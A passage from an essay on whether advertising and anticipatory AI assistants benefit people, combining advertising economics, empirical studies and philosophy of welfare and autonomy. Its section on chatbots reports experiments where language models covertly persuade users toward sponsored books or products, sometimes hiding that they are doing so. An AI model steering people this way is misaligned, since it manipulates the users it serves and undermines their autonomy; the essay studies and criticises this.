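| Changed her tastes | She loses £30 by her old tastes and gains £20 by her new ones |
| Made the course more enjoyable | She gains £20 on the course, plus or minus the effect of the advertisement itself |

If the advertisement informed her, perhaps by telling her that the course takes beginners, then the course was worth £120 to her all along and she had been undervaluing it. George Stigler and Gary Becker took this approach very far in 1977. They proposed that economists should treat people's basic tastes as fixed and explain changes in what they buy by changes in prices, incomes, skill and knowledge, including things people only think they know. In one of their examples, a person who listens to a lot of music gets better at enjoying it and so listens more, though on their account her tastes never changed. They would presumably say the same of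 Mara's love of singing after a year in a choir.

This is a reasonable description of someone learning to hear harmony, but it can cover almost anything. If a gambler plays more each month, we could say he has become skilled at enjoying slot machines. When a theory counts every such change as a gain in skill, we can't use it to tell whether an advertisement has changed someone for the worse.

If the advertisement changed Mara's tastes, someone has to decide whether to judge the sale by her old tastes or her new ones. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman found in 1978 that this choice sometimes doesn't matter, because a company with some power over its prices can advertise too much by either standard. Suppose such a company spends a last £1,000 on advertising and just earns it back, making £400 in profit from new customers and £600 by charging slightly more to people who would have bought anyway.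 That £600 has only moved from the customers to the company. The new customers were barely persuaded, so even by their new tastes they gain almost nothing. Society has therefore spent £1,000 to gain about £400. By the new customers' old tastes the gain is smaller still, since they paid more than they thought the product was worth before the advertising.

The result applies only to the last part of an advertising budget, and only if advertising raises prices, so it doesn't show that all advertising is wasteful. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected that judging by one fixed set of tastes leaves out any enjoyment that advertising adds to a product. The result also doesn't settle Mara's case, because she is worse off judged by her old tastes but better off judged by her new ones.

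Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed the third account in 1993. They treat an advertisement as something people consume along with the product, as they eat butter with toast. The advertisement's images of happy singers might make the course more fun for Mara, a real benefit that requires no change in her tastes. But people don't have to like an advertisement for it to work. Suppose this one makes Mara's quiet evenings feel lonely, and she would have paid £35 to avoid that feeling. Once she has seen it, buying the course is the sensible choice, because it leaves her £15 worse off than if she had never seen the advertisement, while not buying leaves her £35 worse off.

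The seller's records look the same in every case. To find out whether advertising benefits people, researchers have to measure something other than sales.

### How much advertisements sell

The best evidence on television advertising suggests that companies spend a lot on it even when it has little effect. This weakens Galbraith's inference from the size of advertising budgets that advertising must be powerful. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 brands of supermarket goods by comparing neighbouring American counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets. Shoppers on the two sides are much alike but see different amounts of advertising for a given brand.

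For the median brand, a 1 percent increase in advertising raised sales by about 0.014 percent. At that rate, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 1 percent. For many brands, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. More than 80 percent of brands lost money on the last dollars they spent on advertising, and only a third made a profit on their advertising as a whole.

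So an advertiser can't create a want just by paying for enough airtime. But most of these brands were already familiar, and a person who has eaten a cereal for twenty years has little to learn from another advertisement for it. The method also measures the effect of one brand's advertising on people who see thousands of other advertisements. If all of them together make people want more things, comparing two counties that are both full of advertising won't detect it.

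Advertising may have more effect on sales of unfamiliar brands. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) describes a 2020 study by Vilma Todri in which people spent less online after installing ad blockers, with the largest drop for brands that were new to them. Todri didn't assign the ad blockers at random, so people who installed them may have been changing their habits anyway.

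### Whether buyers are better off

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no advertisements in the newsfeeds of a random 0.5 percent of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this to test whether advertisements make Facebook less valuable to people. In 2022 they offered 53,083 users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The offer would be carried out for some of those who accepted, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

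The median user without advertisements would have needed $31.95 to leave Facebook, and the median user with them $31.04. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the study would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18. Users who saw advertisements did spend 9.4 percent less time on Facebook.

This is good evidence that most users don't much mind the advertisements, but weak evidence about the wants those advertisements produce, because people were pricing Facebook and not what they had bought. Someone could buy a juicer because of an advertisement, use it twice, and value Facebook exactly as before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that annoying advertisements and useful discoveries might have cancelled each other out. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and another had worked there during the research.

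Schnadower Mustri and colleagues looked at the products instead. They had 487 Americans visit websites and copy the links from advertisements they saw there. Research assistants then searched Google for a product similar to each advertised one. A week or more later, participants rated the products from their own advertisements, the products from Google, and random products from other participants' advertisements, without being told which was which.

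Participants found the advertised products more relevant than the random ones, but not much more relevant than those found through Google search. They weren't very interested in any of them. The advertisements also more often came from sellers with very poor ratings for handling complaints. For the roughly half of advertised products that were available from several sellers, the advertised price was on average 7.75 percent below the average price on the first page of search results, but 7.9 percent above the lowest.

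Schnadower Mustri and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with a new group and also asked whether people had already searched for the product. These earlier searches explained why the advertised products seemed more relevant. In the terms used for Mara, the advertisers were mostly responding to wants people already had, and their data gave no sign that they could find unformed ones.

The study covered only physical products that people could order without a subscription, so it left out much of what an assistant might suggest, such as a term in a choir. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to social media, where companies know more about each user.

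### New brands and new kinds of thing

If an advertisement brings a coffee company 50 new customers, its sales rise by the same amount whether those customers all used to buy another brand of coffee, drank tea, or had never wanted a hot drink in the morning. If they switched from another coffee, the advertisement only redirected a want they already had. Galbraith's argument and the case for anticipation are both mainly about people who come to want something they had no want for before.

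Medicine offers some evidence on the difference, because a patient can ask for a brand or for a kind of treatment. Richard Kravitz and colleagues published an experiment in 2005 in which actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 American doctors. Some actors described the symptoms of major depression. Others described an adjustment disorder, a milder low mood after a setback, for which there was little reason to prescribe drugs. Some said they had seen a television advertisement for Paxil, an antidepressant, and asked whether it might help. Others mentioned a television programme about depression and asked about medicine in general, and the rest asked for nothing. The table shows how many came away with a prescription for any antidepressant:

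| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

Asking clearly affected whether people got this kind of drug at all, not only which brand they got. This probably benefited patients with major depression, since doctors often missed the illness when nobody raised it. Patients with an adjustment disorder probably took a drug for no good reason. The advertiser would have counted a sale in both cases, although the same request could help one person and harm another.

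The actors were following a script, so the experiment can't show whether advertisements lead real patients to ask. Bradley Shapiro, who later worked on the study of 288 brands, examined that question in 2018 by comparing counties along the borders between television markets. He found that advertising one antidepressant raised sales of antidepressants as a group, including rival companies' drugs. So advertising can expand demand for a whole kind of product. But antidepressants were already well known, and many of those patients must already have wanted to feel better, so the drug was a new way to get something they wanted.

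There is much less evidence about wants for a new kind of thing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research suggesting that digital advertising may have helped craft beer spread in the United States, but nearly everyone who took up craft beer presumably drank beer already. Participants in the study of targeted advertisements were also mostly familiar with the types of product they saw, even when they didn't know the seller.

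It is hard to study how often advertising creates new ends. When a new kind of product appears, people hear about it from news reports, shop displays and friends as well as advertisements, all within a few months. Researchers would have to find people who had never come across it, keep the advertisements from some of them, and follow everyone for years. Without studies like that, we can't say how often it happens, and the small effects of television advertising for cereal and detergent don't settle the question.

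### Selling through chatbots

A chatbot can answer questions and adjust its pitch to the person it is talking to, which a television advertisement can't. Companies have started selling advertising in chatbots. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

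*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far on what such selling can do. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had been biased and, if so, towards which books.

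| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

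If people had chosen at random, about 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, and the warning and labels didn't reduce it by more than chance could explain.

The chatbots praised sponsored books and tailored their descriptions to the reader, but how they described the other books seems to have mattered even more. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added warnings about the alternatives or described them flatly and briefly. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so this pattern may partly reflect differences between the readers.

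After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book, and the share didn't differ significantly between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine conviction", since people should have been quick to take the dollar if a chatbot had merely pushed them into their choice.

A less dramatic explanation is that many readers may have been almost equally happy with several of the books. Everyone in the study had come to pick a book, and the sponsored ones were selected at random from those that matched the reader's request. A chatbot could then change which book they chose without making them want any book more than before. The researchers had predicted that the chatbots would lead more people to keep their book. They found no such increase, although they could have missed a modest one. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots are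 very good at moving people between similar things, but not that they can create a want for a different kind of thing.

People then learned which books had been sponsored and could change their choice between the book and the dollar. Among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues call this modest, but only about a third had kept the book to begin with, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Learning how they had come to want the book was enough to make these people prefer the dollar.

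An earlier experiment had similar results with a simpler choice. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), people chose between two products after talking to a chatbot that favoured one of them. The researchers estimated that 36 percent would have switched if the chatbot had favoured the other, and people who noticed the attempt to steer them were no less likely to be swayed.

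Chatbots don't need to know much about someone to be persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared advertisements written by a language model with ones written by human experts. When both were tailored to the reader's personality, people preferred the model's 51.1 percent of the time, effectively a tie. When both used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, they preferred the model's 59.1 percent of the time. Neither test compared tailored advertisements with untailored ones, so tailoring may still help.

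In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Participants tended to like an answer less when the advertisement was easier to notice. When the advertisement was labelled "Sponsored", they preferred it at the end of the answer. A company that wants satisfied users and effective advertisements therefore has some reason to make the advertisements hard to spot.

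Evidence from real shops is more encouraging. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied 44,614 customers of a large online retailer who had a question about a product before buying. The retailer randomly gave two thirds of them an AI chatbot and sent the rest an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent. In the retailer's experiments, the extra sales came mainly from more people buying rather than larger orders, and customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings.

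These customers had asked for help, so many were probably close to buying already and only needed an answer. Fang and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase came from information and how much from persuasion, because the retailer didn't let them read the conversations. When the retailer used AI to write its push notifications, which nobody had asked for, the researchers found no detectable effect on sales. That comparison is limited because the other customers also got notifications, written by staff, and only about 40 percent of the AI group received an AI-written one.

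### What carries over to a personal assistant

None of these studies tested an assistant with a year's knowledge of its user. The television results are probably the least informative about such an assistant, because they concern familiar brands and a single message sent to everyone, whatever their mood. Mara's assistant could mention something she has never considered on the evening when she feels most alone, and bring it up again a week later.

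An assistant's knowledge of Mara may help it more in persuading her than in predicting what she would enjoy. Models given hundreds of a person's answers still mostly failed to predict how that person's responses would differ from other people's, and advertisers with people's browsing data mainly found products those people had already searched for. Yet the chatbots selling e-books needed only one short conversation to find a pitch that worked. An assistant might therefore know that Mara misses her sister, and that a line about "finding your people" would move her, without knowing whether she would still like the choir in March.

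The e-book experiment also gives some reason to think an assistant can mention things without pushing people into them. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose them only slightly more often than by chance. A plain sentence about the choir may likewise have much less effect than a pitch. But those readers had come to choose a book and could see alternatives to the sponsored ones, while Mara would see only one choir, on an evening when she wasn't looking for anything.

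Her position also weakens Hayek's reply to Galbraith. He relied on rival sellers and the example of other people to stop any one producer from determining what someone wants. Mara still has colleagues, and there are still posters in the library. But if she comes to hear about most new things through her assistant, it will also decide which rivals she hears about and how appealing they sound. The e-book chatbots seem to have owed much of their success to exactly that power. The more completely an assistant has it, the closer Mara comes to the case in which Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point. (Whether a want produced in this way could still be her own is a further question, on which the philosophers Robert Arrington and Roger Crisp disagreed in the 1980s.)

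## Whether satisfying a created want benefits the person

Suppose the assistant has talked Mara into wanting to join the choir, and she now sings with it every Tuesday. According to the third premise of the case for anticipation, satisfying this want makes her better off. Galbraith denied that whoever creates a want can take credit for satisfying it. But whether Mara benefits depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call *welfare* or *well-being*.

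The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists think only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The case for anticipation draws mainly on desire theories, because if getting what we want makes our lives go well, an assistant that correctly predicts and fulfils our wants seems bound to do good.

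### Adding up satisfied wants

The simplest desire theory gives each of a person's wants a number for its strength and does a sum:

welfare = total strength of her satisfied wants − total strength of her unsatisfied wants

Suppose Mara wants coffee in the house (with a strength of 3) and wants to see her sister this month (6), and she gets both. She also wants company (8) and doesn't get it. Adding the strengths of her satisfied wants and subtracting that of the unsatisfied one gives 3 + 6 − 8 = 1. If the assistant finds her some company, her total rises to 17. But the assistant could instead leave her alone in her flat and make her want, with a strength of 10, the white kitchen tiles she already has, which would raise her total to 11. If it then gives her an equally strong want for the floor she already has, her total reaches 21, so by this measure she is better off than she would have been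 with company.

The best-known objection to such sums comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though going without for more than an hour would be very painful. You have ample supplies for life, so that never happens, and you otherwise live as you do now.

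Most people would refuse the drug and would regret the addiction if Parfit injected them anyway, though their regret might be mild. If each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10 and the wish to be free of it counts for 2 a day, the drug adds 8 points to the total every day. The simple theory therefore implies that Parfit has benefited them.

One possible repair is to ignore any want that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it would imply that agony is not bad for the person who feels it. A man in agony strongly wants it to stop, but he would also prefer not to have that want, because on Parfit's account a sensation that he didn't mind would not be painful.

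Parfit suggests counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, even after years of injections, so the drug makes your life worse. The morning desires don't count separately because you already considered them when you compared the two lives. Mara might well prefer a life with the choir, but she would hardly choose a life because it included a passion for her own tiles.

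Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the drug is as bad as it sounds. If you want an injection while you are having it, you presumably enjoy it, and Parfit's own account of pleasure implies that you do. Parfit would then be acting much like a friend who introduces you to a food you come to crave every day and can always get. Heathwood also questions whether global preferences should always take priority. Someone with a severe religious upbringing may disapprove of innocent pleasures she regularly enjoys. She would do best to lose the disapproval, but if she can't, she may still be better off with the pleasures. If Mara grew up believing that singing for fun is a waste of time, a theory that counts only global preferences could imply that a choir she loves is bad for her.

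These replies rely on the drug being pleasant, so they don't cover a craving that brings no enjoyment. But a desire theorist can exclude such cravings without appealing to global preferences. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to get it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. A man who checks his phone forty times a day is disposed to check it, but he may not be genuinely attracted to doing so.

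### Kate and the red tree

The philosopher Christoph Fehige questions whether creating and satisfying a want is worth anything in itself. He imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Her new want is already satisfied, but it is hard to see what good we have done her.

The case seems odd partly because the tree has nothing to do with Kate. In a similar case, Parfit meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants him to be cured, and never hears of him again. If the stranger recovers, that doesn't seem to make Parfit's own life go better, so he considers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. That theory would exclude Kate's want about the tree. But if the pill instead made her want to be wearing brown shoelaces, and she was wearing them, the want would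 be about her own life and she would still seem to have gained nothing.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, which Fehige calls *antifrustrationism*, only frustrated preferences make a difference, and they make things worse. The assistant that gives Mara a want for her own tiles and then satisfies it therefore leaves her no better or worse off.

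The political philosopher Brian Barry drew a related distinction in 1989, between satisfying the desires people have and creating new desires that are satisfied. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls a desire theory *proactive* if it counts a new satisfied desire as a benefit, and *reactive* if it holds that a person can benefit only from having her existing desires satisfied. A reactive theory gives the right answer about Kate, but Dietz argues that every way of stating one in general terms has significant drawbacks.

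The word "existing" causes trouble. If it covers only the wants Mara has today, then nothing the assistant does for the wants she will have at seventy can benefit her. If it instead covers only the wants she would have whatever the assistant did, the assistant could make her long for a choir and then bar her from it without harming her. Fehige avoids that second result by counting the frustration of new wants but not their satisfaction. But suppose Mara acquires a hundred wants to do with singing and satisfies all of them except a mild wish for a solo. If nothing else in her life is affected, Fehige's view has the uncomfortable implication that she is slightly worse off than if she had never heard of the choir.

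Marc Larock defended nearly the opposite view in a 2009 thesis. According to a summary on antinatalism.info, Larock thinks that missing out on a new satisfied preference can harm a person, and that an endless series of them would be in anyone's interest. An assistant designed on that principle would never have a reason to stop giving Mara new wants.

### Introducing someone to music

If Fehige is right about Kate, his reasoning may also rule out benefits that most people accept. Suppose a teacher plays a recording of Bach to a boy who had no wish to hear it. By the end the boy wants to hear it again, so the teacher plays it again. The teacher has created a want and satisfied it, just as we did with Kate, but nearly everyone would say the teacher has done the boy good.

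Fehige's defenders can reply that the boy already wanted to enjoy himself and that Bach was a new way to do it. But that want is so broad that the rule against counting a new want's satisfaction as a benefit would rarely exclude anything people enjoy. The reply also concedes that the boy gains from the enjoyment. He would gain from it even if he had never thought of wanting to enjoy himself.

Kate gets only a match between her want and the world, since she need never see the tree. The boy also hears the music, enjoys it, and may begin to notice how the voices fit together. So Fehige's example is good evidence that the match is worth nothing by itself, but it doesn't show that new interests are worth nothing. This difference also explains why Hayek could be right about novels even though the tiles don't benefit Mara.

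### What a person would want if she knew the facts

A more sophisticated desire theory counts only *informed* desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a preference by having the person vividly picture what is known about its object. In an abstract printed in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), he lists seven defects this test can expose, most of which could affect Mara's answer to the assistant. She might say yes because she is temporarily lonely. She might generalize from one exceptional concert, or fail to distinguish listening from singing. She might overlook the hard chairs, or believe falsely that everyone goes for a drink afterwards. Brandt also includes preferences that come from teachers' suggestions, and an assistant that calls her "a singer at heart" could influence her in the same way.

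A want can survive this test and still do a person no good. A smoker may picture a diseased lung in detail and want a cigarette as much as ever. Another American philosopher, Peter Railton, therefore asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. The smoker's informed self may well want her not to want cigarettes. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

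On Railton's theory, joining the choir can be good for Mara before she has any wish to sing, because an informed version of her might want her to join. The assistant may have to interest her in the choir before she will join, but creating that want isn't what makes the choir good for her.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The theory needs a judge who knows what each possible life would be like, and two philosophers argued in the mid-1990s that no such judge could fill this role. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable because people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life changes how another feels. A fully informed Mara would need to know what a first rehearsal is like for a nervous beginner and what it is like to have sung professionally for thirty years. But once she knows the soprano's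 life, she can no longer hear the first rehearsal as a beginner would.

She might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But we have no particular reason to trust the judgment of someone who remembers dozens of lifetimes, and her verdict might change from day to day. Sobel also worries that such a being might see an ordinary human life as most of us see severe brain damage, and decide that her actual self would be better off dead.

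Connie Rosati questions whether an informed self's preferences have authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning everything might change Mara so much that the actual Mara has no reason to care what her informed self prefers. Robert Noggle similarly says in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person's own. Rosati also doubts that one person could appreciate every life, because appreciating a life can depend on having a certain character. For example, someone may have to be shy to know what a shy woman gets from a choir.

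Defenders of the theory have some good replies. We can ask the informed Mara what she would want if she were about to become the actual Mara again, with her ordinary tastes and limited knowledge. She then has a reason to take the actual Mara's concerns seriously and not to wish her dead. If informed judges disagree about which of two lives is better for Mara, we can accept that neither is. Some writers on AI alignment suggest that the judge need not be a person, since an AI system could hold the facts and predict how Mara would decide if she knew them. But her decision might depend on the order in which she learned the facts, and language models are still poor at predicting even how one person's survey answers will differ from other people's.

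It may be more useful to ask for less information. To decide about one choir, Mara needs to know about the chairs, the altos, the weekend concerts and how other beginners got on, but she doesn't need to have lived as a soprano. This is sensible advice for an assistant, but it weakens informed desire as a theory of what welfare is. Deciding which facts are relevant requires some idea of what would make the choir good for Mara, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

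### The choir and two cravings

We can compare the theories by applying them to Mara's choir and two wants that an assistant might create. The first is for a phone game that offers a free prize every night at ten. Mara badly wants to collect the prize and always can, but she gets no pleasure from it and would rather be rid of the habit. The second is for a game that is the same except that she enjoys it. In the table, we assume that she enjoys the choir and prefers her life with it, and that all three activities fill time she would otherwise have spent on nothing much.

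| Theory | Choir | Game she doesn't enjoy | Game she enjoys but wants to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of satisfied wants | Good | Good, if the craving is strong enough | Good, if the craving is strong enough |
| Global preferences | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Informed desire | Good, if her informed self would want it for her | Probably bad | Depends on her informed self |
| Hedonism | Good | No benefit | Good |
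| Objective list | Good, for the friends, skill and beauty | No benefit | Little or no benefit |

Only the simple sum implies that the game that gives her no pleasure benefits her, so an assistant's designers can reject that game without settling which theory of welfare is right. The theories differ much more on the game she enjoys. A hedonist has to count its pleasure in its favour, however the assistant got her to play. But people sometimes have good reason to turn down a more pleasant state of mind. Parfit recalls that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric.

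Desire theories have trouble with people who want strange things even when well informed. Parfit adapts John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could do great work in mathematics and still prefers to count. If an assistant had given him this passion, an informed-desire theory might still imply that satisfying it benefits him. An objective list theory avoids that result. Parfit's sample list also includes being manipulated and being deceived among the things that are bad for people, so an assistant's use of either to create a want could count against the benefit of satisfying it. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and an assistant that followed its maker's list regardless of what Mara wanted would be paternalistic.

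Parfit ends by describing a theory that combines the two ideas. On this view, it is good for someone to do something worthwhile while strongly wanting to do it. Pleasure in worthless things has no value, and neither does knowledge or love that brings the person no pleasure. The theory fits the choir example well. Dragging Mara to rehearsals she hates would do her little good, so it matters that she wants to sing. But wanting to sing is not enough to make singing good for her.

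### More than wanting it and having it

A person can therefore want something, get it, and gain nothing, so the third premise is false as it stands. One way to check whether Mara has gained is to imagine taking away the want and its object together. If Kate stopped caring about the tree and someone painted it brown, she would lose nothing. The same would be true of Mara if she lost both the joyless game and her craving for it. But if she lost the choir and her wish to sing, she would lose the pleasure of Tuesdays, some friends and a growing skill, even if she no longer minded. Someone who loves the taste of coffee would lose a pleasure, while someone who drinks it only to stop a headache that coffee itself causes would lose nothing.

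Passing this check isn't enough, because the choir may have replaced something better. The assistant also can't settle the matter by asking Mara in March whether she is glad she joined. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home reading *King Lear*. He would be glad of his choice either way, so being glad doesn't show that he chose the better evening. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. Mara might be mildly glad she joined the choir, but she would have been very glad of her weekends in Leeds if she hadn't.

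Her lack of interest beforehand doesn't show that the choir is bad for her. Heathwood describes a person who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if he did. It is implausible that his usual dull meal is better for him just because he wants it now.

The comparison becomes much harder when a new want replaces the things a person cares about most. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, career and circle of friends, with a pill that gradually makes you want them and stop missing your old life. Heathwood thinks that the new life would be better for him, because it would satisfy more of the desires he would have in it, though he wouldn't choose it and doesn't think refusing is irrational. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, discusses a similar pill, which would make a happily married philosopher abandon his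 wife or husband, friends and career for the solitary pleasure of reading science. St. Jules argues that if he prefers not to take it, taking it would be worse for him, however satisfied he would be afterwards. (Which of a person's preferences should judge such a change is a question in its own right.)

Mara's choir is nothing like that pill if it takes up only her free Tuesdays. The assistant has done her good only if it has brought her something worth having apart from the satisfied want, such as enjoyment, friends or an end to the loneliness she already felt. That benefit must also be worth more to her than what she gave up, and she should still think so once she knows about the weekend concerts. Her attendance record would be little evidence of this, since she might go just as faithfully out of habit.

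## When a new want counts as the person's own

Suppose the choir has done Mara good. She has friends, she sings better than she did, and she wouldn't go back to spending Tuesdays as she used to. She could still complain that the wish to sing was never really hers, because software that reads her mail gave it to her. This is a complaint about *autonomy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, and not the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". The fourth premise of the case for anticipation depends on autonomy, since an assistant hardly respects Mara's authority over her life if it creates the wants it acts on.

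A want can be a person's own even if it came from someone else. Hayek pointed out that nearly all our wants begin with other people. Mara, for example, could not have invented choral singing by herself. A test of autonomy has to count the wants she picked up from teachers and friends as her own, while excluding any that a hypnotist planted in her.

### Approving of one's own wants

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and take it, but one hates the craving and the other is glad of it. The craving is a *first-order desire*, a desire to do or have something. The addict's attitude to the craving is a *second-order desire*, a desire about a desire. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. Only the willing addict's craving passes this test, although both addicts behave the same way. The philosopher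 Gerald Dworkin defended a similar test.

Under this test, Mara's desire to sing counts as her own if she is glad to have it, wherever it came from. A craving to open a phone game at ten every night does not count if she would rather be rid of it.

But if a want needs Mara's approval before it counts as hers, the approval seems to need approving too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments". Later he thought it was enough for her to be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her.

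Being satisfied with a want may stop the regress, but it makes the problem of manipulation worse. An assistant that can get Mara to want to sing may also be able to get her to approve of wanting it, perhaps by telling her every week how much she has grown. If it does this well, she will feel no resistance. Richard Lippke raised a similar worry about advertising in 1989. According to Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Lippke thought advertisements sell a way of life along with the product, so people who have absorbed that way of life unsurprisingly approve of the wants that go with it.

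In his version of the test, Dworkin answers this by requiring that the person reach her approval with *procedural independence*, meaning free of influences that undermine her ability to reflect. That seems right, but it means approval alone can't settle whether a want is her own. We also need to know which influences undermine reflection, and a person can't always tell by looking inward.

The test can also be too strict. People often disapprove of traits that are authentically theirs, such as a quick temper. If Mara's parents taught her that singing is a waste of time, she may love it and be ashamed of loving it, and it would be odd to conclude that only the shame is her own.

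### Arrington and Crisp on advertising

Robert Arrington used Frankfurt's test to defend advertisers. In *Advertising and behavior control* (1982), he argues that a want is alien only if the person disowns it, as a kleptomaniac may disown the urge to steal. He imagines seeing a television commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a hair dye, and suddenly wanting to be young again. He doesn't think a want is alien just because it is new, since his liking for Erik Satie's music was also new once and was his own from the start. He disowns the desire for A-1 Steak Sauce that repeated commercials have given him, but he accepts most of the other wants he owes to advertising. His evidence is that he often buys the same products again "without regret or remorse".

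In a 1987 reply, *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Roger Crisp argues that many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A want that an advertiser produces in that way will conflict with this desire, however much the person likes the product. Repeat purchases don't prove that the want is the person's own, because they might only show how well the manipulation worked. Crisp makes an exception for actors, who work on an audience's feelings in ways it doesn't notice but is happy to accept.

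Suppose a commercial shows a man dyeing his hair, then in a position of authority, surrounded by admiring women. A viewer buys the dye and says he wants to look young. According to Crisp, a link between the dye and the viewer's unconscious desires for power and sex actually moved him, and he could never give himself that link as a good reason for buying it. Because he didn't know about the link, he couldn't weigh it either, so Crisp thinks he never really made a decision.

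They also disagree about what it takes to control someone. Arrington says a controller must intend a person to act in a certain way, bring the action about, and intend to ensure that every necessary condition for it is met. A brainwasher does all this, but a teacher doesn't, because what students learn also depends on their own interests. Advertisers are like teachers in this respect, since they rely on desires for youth or adventure that people already have.

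Crisp's counterexample to Arrington's account is an evil genius who has put electrodes in Crisp's brain to make him dance a jig. The electrodes work by linking the dance to a desire for power that Crisp already has. Because the evil genius hasn't supplied every condition, Arrington's account wrongly implies that Crisp is not under control. Crisp proposes instead that we control people when we cause them to act for reasons they could not accept as good. A student can learn that her education gave her a belief and still hold it, but a victim of brainwashing couldn't keep his belief if he accepted the truth about how he got it.

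Crisp has the better argument about control, but his wider claim that all persuasive advertising overrides autonomy is much weaker. His clearest example is a New Jersey cinema that reportedly sold more ice cream by flashing messages too briefly for anyone to notice. Aylsworth points out that nobody has replicated this result and that the original study was a hoax. Crisp also suggests that if some people don't mind being manipulated, this is evidence of how deeply others have manipulated them, but on that reasoning no customer's contentment could count as evidence against his claim.

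Neither Arrington nor Crisp had measurements of advertising's effects, but those we have now support Arrington about the advertising of his day. Television advertising adds so little to most supermarket brands' sales that most viewers evidently still decide for themselves. The chatbots that persuaded readers to choose sponsored e-books are much closer to what Crisp feared.

The dispute matters for blame as well as for respect. In *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, Vaidya considers someone who buys a hair product knowing that it may pollute. If she bought it freely, she is responsible for the pollution, but if an advertiser manipulated her into buying it, she arguably isn't.

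### Learning how a want arose

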